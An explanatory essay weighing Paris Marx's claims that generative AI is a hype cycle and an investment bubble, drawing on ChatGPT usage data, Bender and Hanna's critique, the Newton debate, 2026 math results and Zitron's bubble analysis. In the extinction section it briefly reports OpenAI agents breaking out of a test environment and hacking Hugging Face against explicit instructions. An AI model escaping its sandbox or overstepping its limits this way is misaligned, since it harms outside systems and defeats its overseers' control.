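# Paris Marx on generative AI hype and the AI bubble

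## Who Paris Marx is, and the argument that generative AI is a hype cycle

Paris Marx is a Canadian technology critic who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us* and writes the newsletter *Disconnect*. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, he has argued that generative AI is another Silicon Valley hype cycle, that companies oversell its abilities, that investment in it is a bubble, and that its owners will use it against ordinary people.

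Marx holds a master's degree from McGill University, where his research on Silicon Valley's influence on transportation led to his first book, *Road to Nowhere* (2022). His second, *Hyperscale*, published in October 2026, is about hyperscale data centers, the very large buildings full of servers that major cloud and AI companies run or rent. In *Hyperscale is out in two weeks!*, Marx (2026) called it the first book from a major publisher to chronicle their construction and the backlash against it. He writes from the left. The premise of his podcast, Tech Won't Save Us, according to the description of its episode *Generative AI is Not Inevitable*, is that separating technology from politics has consequences for everyone, especially the vulnerable. The notes to *Too Much Computer* (2026), an episode about the new book, describe hyperscale data centers as "a product of capitalist financialization",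 meaning roughly that what companies build depends more on the search for financial returns than on public need.

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, video or code in response to a request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. By a hype cycle, Marx means a recurring pattern in which the tech industry promotes a new product as world-changing, draws in investment, then drops the product for the next one. The AI bubble claim is that spending on AI and the prices of AI companies far exceed what the technology can earn, so both must fall sharply. A product can stay in use after a bubble bursts, as the internet did after the dot-com crash of 2000, so evidence that people keep using ChatGPT is more directly relevant to the hype cycle argument than to the bubble claim.

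### The essay of July 2023

Marx set out the hype-cycle argument in "The ChatGPT revolution is another tech fantasy", a *Disconnect* essay of July 27, 2023, which the blog Climateer Invest (2023) excerpted at length. His explanation starts with interest rates. Tech companies had operated on the assumption that rates would stay low, and cheap capital let them lose large sums for years as long as they grew quickly. When central banks raised rates fast, for the first time in over a decade, capital became scarce and the losses became hard to justify.

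The industry's latest big bets failed in the same period. Enthusiasm for cryptocurrency peaked in November 2021, and a series of crashes and bankruptcies followed through 2022. Many firms experimented with the metaverse, the virtual world that Mark Zuckerberg's company Meta promoted, but gave up once they saw that the public considered it a joke. Growth was slowing, the pandemic boom had ended, and large companies were laying off staff. In Marx's account, the industry therefore had no "next big thing" to show investors when it most needed one.

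Marx based the claim that Silicon Valley depends on bubbles on the work of Malcolm Harris, who wrote *Palo Alto: A History of California, Capitalism, and the World*. Harris holds that the industry learned from the dot-com crash to keep creating bubbles, profit from each until it collapsed, and then start again, rather than to avoid another bust. If Harris is right, collapses are a normal part of the business, and the people who profit before a collapse have little reason to prevent it.

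Marx wrote that investors were waiting for a new idea when ChatGPT arrived. Nobody had to plan the timing, because investors wanted a story and a chatbot that anyone could try for free made a very good one. Within weeks the product went from obscure to widely known, and reports of its magical qualities ran beside warnings about jobs, society and human survival. Marx was not surprised that so many people tried a free tool that news programs kept discussing.

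He also saw a parallel with the automation scare of about a decade earlier, when the industry and much of the press announced that self-driving cars would soon replace truck and taxi drivers, robotic arms would replace baristas, and software would replace artists and journalists. Marx remembered those predictions as breathless and expected the new ones to fail too, although he also forecast, in the essay's subtitle, that generative AI would be "deployed against everyone else".

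Marx's account of 2022 persuasively explains why so much money and attention moved so fast, but it is weaker as a forecast. Most people knew the robots of the 2010s only from news stories, whereas tens of millions had already used ChatGPT themselves. An industry that needs something new to promote may also sometimes find a useful product. To argue that ChatGPT would fade as the metaverse had, Marx needed some sign that interest was already declining.

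### The traffic figures

He found it in data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates how many people visit websites. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Drops About 10% in Traffic as the Novelty Wears Off* (2023), published on July 3, estimated that worldwide visits to the ChatGPT website fell 9.7% from May to June, the first monthly decline since ChatGPT's launch. Unique visitors fell 5.7%, and visits from the United States fell 10.3%. Similarweb concluded, much as Marx did, that the novelty had worn off and that chatbots would now have to prove their worth. Marx pointed out that boosters had used Similarweb's figures earlier in the year to advertise ChatGPT's rise.

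These were preliminary estimates, and they covered only the website. OpenAI had released an iPhone app in May, which could have drawn people away from the site. Similarweb also reported that visits to Character.AI, a rival chatbot site, fell 32% in June, but later added that growth in the use of Character.AI's app had more than made up for the loss. Meanwhile, traffic to OpenAI's site for software developers rose 3.1%.

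Defenders of generative AI had another explanation, that schools had closed for the summer. Pastis (2023), in *ChatGPT suddenly ‘isn’t booming anymore,’ Google A.I. researcher says*, reported that François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had observed searches for ChatGPT falling while searches for the video game Minecraft rose. Chollet inferred that children were playing instead of doing homework. The data scientist Sam Gilbert had found that homework was the second most common purpose in American Google searches about ChatGPT, after job applications.

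Marx replied that growth had begun to stall in March, well before the end of term. He added that even if students did account for the drop, it was a poor sign for a new product that was supposedly only beginning to transform how people live and work. Chollet agreed with the second point. He believed in the holiday effect but still concluded that adoption was "stagnating", because in a real boom new users more than make up for any seasonal dip. He noted that Facebook had kept growing through the summers when it was an app for college students.

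Evidence for the holiday effect came within weeks. Cyprus Mail (2023) reported Similarweb's figures for August, when visits fell another 3.2% to 1.43 billion, after drops of about 10% in each of the two previous months. Unique visitors, however, rose slightly, from 180 million to 180.5 million. American traffic also rose slightly as schools reopened, and the share of younger users began to recover. But the average visit had shortened from 8.7 minutes in March to 7 minutes in August, which fits Marx's view that enthusiasm had started to cool in the spring.

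Later data confirm that schoolwork on ChatGPT is strongly seasonal. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) reports that American prompts about classwork and homework peak at more than 460 million messages a week in term and stay above 180 million in summer, a fall of about three-fifths. But tutoring made up only roughly 10% of all messages in June 2025, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University. If a tenth of all use fell by three-fifths, total use would fall by about 6%. This estimate is crude, because it combines American and worldwide figures and students may have been a larger share of users in 2023. It suggests that the holidays could explain a good part of the June drop, but perhaps not all of it. Marx was too quick to dismiss the explanation, though he had reason to think it incomplete.

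### The audience after 2023

The slump did not last, though the later user figures are not directly comparable with the early ones. The 100 million users of January 2023 were people who used ChatGPT at least once that month. OpenAI has since counted people who use it at least once a week, so a weekly total of the same size describes a more active audience.

By that weekly measure, ChatGPT had 100 million users in November 2023 and more than 200 million in August 2024, according to Willison's *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported 300 million for December 2024 and over 400 million for February 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced more than 800 million, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). That is an eightfold rise in just under two years.

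Growth continued in 2026, though more slowly. OpenAI counted 900 million weekly users in late February and passed a billion active users in the summer, later than it had planned and amid stronger competition, according to CTV News. The billion covered all of OpenAI's products, including its programming tool Codex. The latest figure, 1.2 billion weekly users, comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on September 29. It also covers all products, so it is not exactly comparable with the earlier ChatGPT figures.

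OpenAI produced all of these counts, but outside estimates of web traffic show the same trend. Visits to ChatGPT more than doubled in the year to April 2025, and session length doubled too, reversing the decline of 2023. People were also no longer using it mainly as a novelty. In UNU's breakdown, practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up 77% of messages in June 2025.

Marx set no date for ChatGPT's decline, but he wrote that the June figures exposed a "fragile foundation" and compared the product with others that the public had largely forgotten a few years after launch. He was wrong about this. Four years after its release, ChatGPT has a far larger audience than it had in the summer of 2023, and the industry has not dropped it for something else.

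User counts don't show how much the product is worth to its users, or whether they would pay what it costs to run. OpenAI reported in 2026 that ChatGPT had over 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. The publicity for Marx's later work *Hyperscale* still describes tech giants "scrambling to meet dubious market demand". That phrase was out of date by October 2026 if "demand" means people who want to use the product, but it is easier to defend if it means customers who will cover the cost of the data centers.

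### How ChatGPT became a sensation

The later numbers are consistent with Marx's other contention, that promotion and press coverage drove the early boom, because even a lasting product can owe its first hundred million users to publicity. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) is the most detailed study of that publicity. Bareis, a researcher at the University of Fribourg, examined material from November 2022 to August 2024. It comprised the websites of six chatbots (including archived versions), public statements by 17 prominent tech figures, and 86 *New York Times* articles drawn from several hundred search results. Bareis coded the texts interpretively for metaphors, motifs and storylines and did not measure how often each occurred.

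Bareis identified four elements. Companies presented language models as sources of knowledge, which Bareis calls "strategic ignorance"; ChatGPT's landing page invited visitors to ask it anything, although the model had no access to current information and often made things up. Journalists then focused on uncanny behavior. The best-known case is the *Times* columnist Kevin Roose's published conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had urged him to leave his wife. The press also portrayed the tech giants as being in a battle, and Bareis found that the newspaper pushed this metaphor harder than the executives did. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the *Times* that talk of a "race" sometimes worried him. The last element was the language of salvation and apocalypse, which peaked with two open letters in 2023. One asked laboratories to pause training for six months, and the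 other compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a risk of extinction.

This largely supports Marx's description of the launch, with one correction. Marx wrote of an industry and its "media mouthpieces", whereas Bareis describes companies, reporters, politicians and a willing audience encouraging one another, with no single party in control. Bareis also gives some credit to the product, whose chat format invited play and made people feel that they were dealing with a mind. Publicity alone was not enough, since Meta's chatbot, BlenderBot, flopped after its release in August 2022 even though Meta was the far more famous company.

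The study offers limited support for Marx. Bareis defines hype as the promotion of something "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible", and so assumes that the promises were empty rather than showing it. The study documents the publicity around ChatGPT in detail, but it has no data on investment, as Bareis acknowledges. It also has none on why people signed up, so it cannot separate the users whom the publicity attracted from those who came because a friend or colleague had found the chatbot useful.

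Marx and Bareis agree closely about the apocalyptic warnings. Bareis argues that the open letters drew attention away from present questions, such as who owns the models and the data, and notes that no company paused its work. Marx argued similarly against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who warns of its dangers, in *Geoffrey Hinton’s misguided views on AI* (*Disconnect*, 2024). He kept to this view in the October 15 interview for Democracy Now!'s *Hyperscale* (2026), calling the idea that AI might decide to wipe out humanity "a mix of science fiction and delusion" and an effective distraction from real harms. The warnings clearly did bring chatbots attention, but that doesn't settle whether the people who gave them were sincere, or right. Selling the models also seems an unlikely motive for a call to stop training new ones for six months.

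## Whether AI's abilities are overstated, and the episode with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna

Marx's account of a hype cycle depends on his judgment that generative AI falls short of its publicity. In the July 2023 essay that Climateer Invest excerpted, he wrote that the technology's reputation was "much more hot air than real promise" and doubted that the industry's claims had ever matched what it could do.

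He was more specific in December 2024, when he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, "little more than a sci-fi dream" of executives and engineers who grew up on such stories. In that article, Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, he saw little reason to expect generative AI to improve exponentially forever, and "ample reason" to believe its promoters exaggerate what it can do, for both ideological and commercial reasons. On September 25, 2026, in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, he wrote that warnings of doom make AI companies' products "appear far more capable than they are in practice".

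In these statements Marx compares what companies promise with what they deliver, and he forecasts that AGI will not arrive. He doesn't name tasks that the systems will never manage. Companies usually promise more than they deliver, so the comparison is easy to defend in almost any year, and what matters is the size of the gap. The linguist Emily Bender has given his listeners a technical reason to expect a large one.

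### Two episodes with Bender

Bender, a professor at the University of Washington, came on *Tech Won't Save Us* on April 13, 2023, for the episode *ChatGPT Is Not Intelligent w/ Emily M. Bender*. According to the show notes, the episode covers what it means to call ChatGPT a "stochastic parrot", why Elon Musk wanted a pause in AI development, and how the industry's language tricks people into accepting its narratives.

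Emily Bender returned to Tech Won't Save Us in May 2025 with Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute. The Nation, which partners with the podcast, posted their conversation on May 22 as *Generative AI Is Not Inevitable* (2025). According to the podcast's notes, they discussed the harms of generative AI, ways to resist it, and how the industry holds the public's interest even as companies struggle with "unmet promises". They also discussed a *New York Magazine* report on the consequences of students' growing use of ChatGPT. The report is a good example of a possible harm, but it is an odd example of an unmet promise because the students evidently found that ChatGPT did what they wanted.

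The guests, Bender and Hanna, had just published *The AI Con* (2025). They explain in the book that they wrote it in late 2024, at what felt like the height of the bubble, and that their main aim was to inhibit the next one. They treat "AI" as a sales term. Bender told KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* (2025) that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that people have used it since 1955 to raise money for "some magic do-everything technology".

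That view explains the book's choice of examples. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020, and Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, in 2023, after facial recognition software wrongly matched each of them to a suspect. The cases are strong evidence that officials trust software too readily, but they aren't evidence about what ChatGPT can or can't do, because facial recognition is not generative AI.

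Bender also objects to what she calls "citations to the future", in which promoters concede that a system has problems now but ask people to judge it by what it will do later. She pointed out that nobody accepts a car's fuel economy because a later model will do better. Her rule is fair, and it also applies to critics, who have to revise their judgment when the current product improves.

### What the argument about form and meaning supports

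Bender starts from the fact that a word has both a form (its spelling or sound) and a meaning (what speakers use it to talk about). Fluent speakers take in both at once and seldom notice the difference. A language model learns only which pieces of words tend to occur with which others in a large collection of text. It has the forms without the things they refer to, and it doesn't intend to tell anyone anything. Its output still looks like something a person might write, so readers try to work out what the writer meant, as they do with all writing in their own language, and imagine a mind that isn't there. The phrase "stochastic parrot", from a 2021 paper that Bender wrote with Timnit Gebru and others, is shorthand for this argument ("stochastic" means governed by chance).

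Bender had made the case earlier in the 2020 "octopus paper", written with the computational linguist Alexander Koller. *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile by Weil (2023), opens with the paper's thought experiment. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages, although it has never seen anything they write about. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It manages small talk well. But when the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it knows nothing about bears or sticks except which words usually surround them.

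Current chatbots answer that kind of question quite sensibly. Perhaps huge quantities of text contain more information about the world than the thought experiment allows, or perhaps a program can give sound advice without understanding it. Bender can accept the second explanation and keep her view of understanding, but she could not then use the octopus to predict which questions a chatbot will fail to answer sensibly.

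People conflate three conclusions here: that chatbots don't understand, that they are unreliable, and that they are not useful. The argument best supports the first, but even that is disputable because it assumes that meaning needs a link to the world or to a speaker's intention, which text alone cannot supply. Critics reply that predicting text well enough requires some internal model of what the text describes. Developers now also train models on images and on feedback about whether an answer is correct or code runs, which gives the models some contact with things outside language. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell credits AI with major achievements in mathematics, biology and weather prediction, but holds that appearing to understand language differs from understanding it as humans do.

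The argument is a reason to expect chatbots to make errors. Choosing a likely next word doesn't involve checking whether the resulting sentence is true, and chatbots are known for inventing sources. But how often they go wrong has to be measured, and it varies from one model to the next.

The argument does not show that chatbots are useless. A pocket calculator is useful even though it understands nothing, and a computer program that works is worth having whatever produced it. Bender also doubts the technology's value for other reasons. She told KQED that, whether or not it does what its sellers claim, she doesn't want a future in which people deal with screens instead of one another. Many people share that preference, which doesn't depend on how well chatbots do on tests.

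### Useful, but worth the cost?

Molly White, a writer known for her criticism of cryptocurrency, dismissed AI tools as more or less useless after her first attempts to use them went badly. By April 2024, when she published *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, she had changed her mind. She had asked Anthropic's model Claude to proofread her newsletter, and five of the eight problems it listed were real errors, including one inside a quotation. ChatGPT wrote her a short program that worked once she changed a file path. On another project, she had to turn off the coding assistant Copilot because it kept suggesting plausible code that didn't work. She likened the tools to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern.

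White also gave a good example of the exaggeration Marx complains about. A Microsoft commercial during the Super Bowl showed someone asking Copilot to write the code for a 3D open-world game. When White typed in the same request, Copilot returned an apology that the task was too complex for a single response, along with a few lines of code that move one object around.

She concluded that the benefits were real but small compared with the harms, which included electricity use, badly paid data work and large amounts of junk text. She warned other critics that dismissing AI outright weakens their case, because readers who have found it helpful will stop believing them. The warning applies better to Marx's "hot air" remark of 2023 than to his later position. By December 2024 he was writing that AI "can both suck and be dangerous", and that some uses are real and others fake.

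White overstated one limit when she wrote that the way language models work prevents them from producing novel ideas. That was a common opinion in early 2024, but mathematical results from 2026 have contradicted it.

### The exchange with Casey Newton

Marx wrote that line about AI in response to Casey Newton, a technology journalist who publishes the newsletter Platformer. In December 2024, after attending a Berkeley conference on AI's risks, Newton divided AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He wrote that people outside the industry tend to believe that AI "is fake and sucks", while people who work on it tend to believe that it "is real and dangerous", and he sided with the second group.

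Newton's evidence was uneven. He cited ChatGPT's large audience and the quarter of a trillion dollars that tech companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, although he admitted that investors had misjudged cryptocurrency. He also listed ten things AI had done in 2024, including restoring a patient's lost voice and piecing together fragments of the *Epic of Gilgamesh*. He had said that by "AI" he meant generative AI and language models, but one item on his list was detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice, which is very different from what a chatbot does.

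Newton made a better argument from past predictions. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and the main target of the piece, had published questions that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 answered incorrectly. Newton wrote that by 2023, GPT-4 answered them all correctly. He said skeptics were "staring at the floor" of AI's abilities while developers kept raising the ceiling. Marcus told him that developers had trained the newer models on the published examples, and that models still failed on slight variations. He also compared AI's progress to the growth of babies, who double in size every month or two "until they don't".

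Marx replied the following week that the two camps were a straw man. He accused Newton of collecting overwhelmingly positive stories, and said many of them did not show what Newton said they did. He also recalled that Newton regretted having kept "an open mind" about cryptocurrency. Marx argued that belief in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, leads politicians toward rules that suit the industry, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had promoted the idea for this reason when regulators took an interest. He credited Newton with not asking people to ignore present harms.

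Marx was right about the camps. According to Willison (2024) in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Benjamin Riley, who also answered Newton, counted at least nine kinds of skeptic. Marcus did not fit the caricature either. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, he agreed that society should prepare at once for more dangerous AI. He wrote that he would bet heavily on diminishing returns from language models, but would not bet "the entire species" on them. Marx disagrees with Marcus about superintelligence, which Marcus expects eventually and Marx does not.

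But Marx did not answer the argument about the ceiling. Newton's mistake about cryptocurrency is a reason to distrust his enthusiasm, but it has no bearing on whether GPT-4 could do what GPT-3 could not. Newton's argument also didn't depend on AI improving exponentially forever, because a few more years of rapid progress would be enough to make the skeptics' list of failures obsolete.

### The record in 2026

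Those years of progress did come, most clearly in mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research organization Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning the test could no longer separate the best models.

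Benchmark scores can overstate the ability of a model trained on similar problems, but open problems avoid this because nobody has written down the answer. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it (Douglas, Gross et al., *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

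Another of OpenAI's results is even harder to reconcile with the image of AI as a parrot. Andreas Maier, in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), described an AI-generated proof about how fast the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers must grow as the grids get larger. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so a system that only repeated the prevailing opinion would have given the wrong answer.

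None of this settles whether the models understand mathematics. Bender could say that no understanding is needed when one program produces many candidate steps and another rejects the bad ones. Whether the models understand hardly matters to the user, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. Such checking also solves much of the reliability problem, which helps explain why AI has advanced so far in mathematics and programming.

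Most of life has no proof checker, and results there are more mixed. Three randomized trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 point in different directions:

- In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026). That would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Stronger students gained most.
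- In 18 Tennessee middle schools, Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, found small gains from the Khan Academy learning site with an AI tutor, much like the gains without one. Students seldom used the tutor.
- At an American university, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring*, studied courses taught by 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, enough to take an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

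These trials measured how much students learned, not how well the software can explain algebra. The Tennessee result provides little evidence about the tutor's quality, because the students mostly didn't use it. A very capable tutor could lower grades if students let it do their thinking. The trials are evidence against the promise that access to AI will by itself improve education, which is the kind of promise Marx attacks.

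His claim holds up unevenly. In 2023 and 2024 the advertising often promised much more than the products could do, as White's test of Copilot showed. By September 2026 it was no longer tenable, at least in mathematics, to describe the products in general as far less capable than their makers suggested. Marx does not appear to have answered the mathematical results. That month he emphasized the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account over violent conversations without telling the police, and *Mother Jones* reported that the shooter then planned the attack with ChatGPT on a second account. A chatbot doesn't need great intelligence to do that kind of harm, so the case supports Marx's wish to focus on the present, but it isn't evidence that the technology is weak.

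Other critics no longer rely on the claim that AI is weak. Dave Karpf, who took the skeptics' side against Newton in 2024, now separates the existing technology from the predictions about it. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) wrote that "A.I. isn't vaporware" (the industry's word for products that never appear), but he held that the promised AI future is. Green (2026), in *Deconstructing AI Hype*, goes further and argues that hype is a problem because it concentrates power and resources in the AI industry, not because it misdescribes AI. On that view, teaching people to spot false claims, as Bender and Hanna hope to do, is the wrong remedy, and critics should organize against the industry instead. An advantage of Green's position is that no new proof or benchmark can undermine it.

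### The remark about extinction

Marx is most dismissive of the idea that AI could escape human control and decide within ten years to wipe out humanity, which he called "a mix of science fiction and delusion" in the Democracy Now! interview of October 2026. Bender and Hanna largely agree. Bender told KQED that "doomers" and "boosters" both think AI is imminent and inevitable, and differ only over whether it will kill everyone or solve everything. Hanna added that they are often the same people, and cited the *AI 2027* scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Hanna said he works at OpenAI, but he had resigned in 2024. In a May 2026 episode of Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender made a stronger point, objecting that a speaker had gone from calling a danger possible to treating it as already under way.

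A month before Marx's interview, Phillips (2026) had answered this kind of argument in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, first published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. Phillips grants that talk of AI's terrible power can serve the companies that sell it, but argues that hype doesn't rule out real danger. Many of those raising the alarm are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers with no product to promote. Phillips also points to a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face, despite explicit instructions not to go online.

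Marx had described the feared scenario as one in which chatbots "gain sentience and go after their creators", but the agents in that incident did not need sentience to defy their instructions. Extinction is a far larger claim. Phillips asks readers to accept only that advanced AI may be much more dangerous than critics such as Bender and Hanna allow, not that extinction is especially plausible.

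## Whether the investment is a bubble, and the episodes with Ed Zitron

Whether AI is a bubble depends more on who pays for the models, and how much, than on what the models can do. Marx has discussed this mainly with Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm, hosts the podcast *Better Offline* and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*.

### What Marx predicted, and when

Zitron was a guest on Marx's podcast on March 14, 2024. The Nation published the episode with a transcript as *Silicon Valley Deserves Your Anger, With Ed Zitron* (2024). Marx told him that the hype would "inevitably" fade and that AI companies would then be in trouble "because they don't have a real business model". He said generative AI needed so much money, energy and computing power that nothing would sustain it once the excitement ended. He also couldn't see how Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI runs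 on, would avoid a crash. Part of him suspected that the industry was just trying to hold out until interest rates came down.

Zitron was more cautious about Nvidia, because he thought its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was too capable to fail easily. He said that companies starting to cancel data center projects would be a sign that the boom was turning, and he expected the trouble to start at OpenAI.

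Marx gave no date and named no such sign. His forecast about Nvidia depended on the hype ending first, so the company's later growth doesn't refute it. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was about $22 billion when he spoke and more than five times that by November 2026. Without a date, the forecast is consistent with any amount of growth, so it is not much use to anyone deciding what to do.

His later statements are no more precise. In *Will AI Kill Your Job?*, an episode of Tech Won't Save Us, he and the journalist Brian Merchant discussed whether the bubble was about to burst. On October 22, 2026, Ingrid Burrington, who writes about internet infrastructure, interviewed him about the finances and history behind *Hyperscale*. According to the show's notes, they discussed how companies hide the true costs of data centers to maximize profits "before the overinflated bubble bursts". Zitron returned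 on November 19, 2026, for *Nvidia's Crisis Could Herald an AI Collapse*. Marx does not appear to have said what share price, revenue figure or date would prove him right or wrong.

*Hyperscale* adds a motive. The publicity for the book describes the building boom as a race for "a market monopoly". If that is right, an executive may sensibly build more than customers need, because the winner keeps the market and the losses fall largely on others. This explains how overbuilding could happen but doesn't show that it has. It is also hard to reconcile with what Marx said in 2024, since losing money to win a monopoly is a business model, and a familiar one in the tech industry.

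### How the idea spread in August 2025

Few people in finance shared this view until August 2025, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI. He meant private startups, according to Queen's University's *The AI bubble isn't new*, but traders took the remark as a warning about the whole industry, partly because of a statistic then in the news that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects fail. By December, the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund were among the institutions voicing alarm, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), which also named Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the head of JPMorgan Chase, Jamie Dimon, among business leaders who acknowledged a bubble.

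The statistic comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report from Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, collected 153 survey responses from senior managers at industry conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. About 60% of organizations had looked into an AI tool built for a particular business task, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into regular use with a measurable benefit.

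On those figures, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes organizations that never ran one. General chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organizations reporting deploying one. The sample was small, and the researchers relied on what managers told them rather than on company accounts. The report is fair evidence that businesses struggled to profit from customized AI in early 2025. It doesn't show that 95% of AI projects fail, and it describes models that are now well over a year old.

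### How the bubble is supposed to work

Zitron explained his reasoning at length in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, a November 2025 debate with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Bateman and Zitron, 2025).

Zitron started from the cost of answering a question. With ordinary software, one more user costs the company almost nothing. A language model does a large calculation, called inference, for each reply, and the company pays for the chips and electricity every time. He said he had seen documents showing that OpenAI spent $12.4 billion on inference between the start of 2024 and September 2025. He estimated that this was two or three times its revenue, before it paid for staff or for training new models. He worked out the revenue from the 20% share that OpenAI pays Microsoft, and got a lower figure than press reports had. He also said that Anthropic's bill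 from Amazon's cloud service, about $2.6 billion through September 2025, was slightly more than its revenue, though he did not know how much of that bill was for inference.

Investors cover the difference with cash, and cloud companies cover it with computing power. In the 2024 episode, Zitron cited a report that most of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was in credits for Microsoft's own cloud service. Microsoft could then count OpenAI's use of those credits as business.

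In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which buys $10 billion of chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion more in sales, and its shares may rise because demand looks strong, although no outside customer has paid anything. The best-known example was Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which buys its chips. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Is the Great AI meltdown imminent?* that Nvidia seemed to have retreated to about $20 billion early that year, and he thought the whole arrangement was "poised to collapse".

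Once new investment slows, AI companies have to raise prices to cover their costs, and some customers leave. The higher prices also hurt startups that built products on cheap access to the models, which Zitron calls a "subprime AI crisis". The AI companies then buy less computing power, leaving data center owners with loans to repay on buildings they can't fill. Chip orders fall last, reducing Nvidia's sales.

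The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* cites estimates that big cloud companies' own cash and the market for high-grade bonds could probably cover the roughly $700 billion that data centers need in 2026. By 2030, the estimated need would exceed $1.4 trillion a year, more than those sources can currently provide.

The mechanism is plausible, but circular deals explain only part of Nvidia's sales. Even the full $100 billion, spread over several years, would have been less than the company now sells in one quarter. Most of its revenue comes from customers such as Microsoft and Alphabet, which had large profits long before ChatGPT. Circularity matters more where those companies buy chips to rent computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay with investors' money.

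### Bateman's objections

Bateman said he found ChatGPT valuable. He had used it to work out whether he and his wife should file their taxes jointly, a question that tax software handled badly and that didn't seem worth an accountant's fee. Zitron replied that this was a better version of web search, that a mistake could be costly, and that the example didn't justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Only the last point bears on whether the investment is a bubble, because a service can be worth $20 a month to Bateman and still cost more than that to provide.

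Bateman then pointed out that tech companies often lose money on purpose while they grow. Zitron responded by pointing to the size of the losses. By his figures, Amazon's cloud business used up about $68 billion in today's money over nine years before it became very profitable, and Uber used up about $33 billion. His answer is stronger now, because OpenAI's adjusted operating losses come to $21 billion for the second and third quarters of 2026 alone.

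New Left Review is much closer to Paris Marx's politics than Bateman is, but it takes Bateman's side on this question. It argues that AI firms keep prices low to lock customers in, and can charge what they like once businesses have built AI into their work and leaving would cost too much. It adds that the biggest companies might even gain from a crash by absorbing the ones that fail. The argument depends on customers being unable to switch easily to another model, but Zitron had noted in the debate that Chinese developers kept finding ways to make models more cheaply.

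Zitron was skeptical about advertising because Perplexity, an AI search company, had earned only $20,000 from ads in 2024. Perplexity turned out to be a poor guide, since OpenAI began showing ads in February 2026 and said by August that they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. But Zitron had also said that making ads work is very different from making them a major source of income, and so far he was right. OpenAI's ads were bringing in about $250 million a quarter, and the company was losing more than forty times that.

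Bateman suggested that better models might command higher prices. Zitron, who believed that the models had stopped improving and would stay roughly as they were, replied, "If my grandmother had wheels she'd be a bicycle." This was his worst answer, because within a year the models had improved greatly, especially in mathematics, and OpenAI's revenue had multiplied. A financial forecast that assumes an industry's product won't improve is likely to underestimate its sales.

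Bateman and Zitron agreed that the largest companies would survive a crash. Bateman said that Microsoft and Google were paying for data centers mostly out of their own cash, but Zitron saw debt starting to build up. Google had just sold $25 billion of bonds, and Meta had arranged about $30 billion for one data center through a separate company, which kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet. Bateman was more worried than Zitron about the wider economy. Zitron expected many small investors to lose money but didn't foresee a repeat of the 2008 financial crisis.

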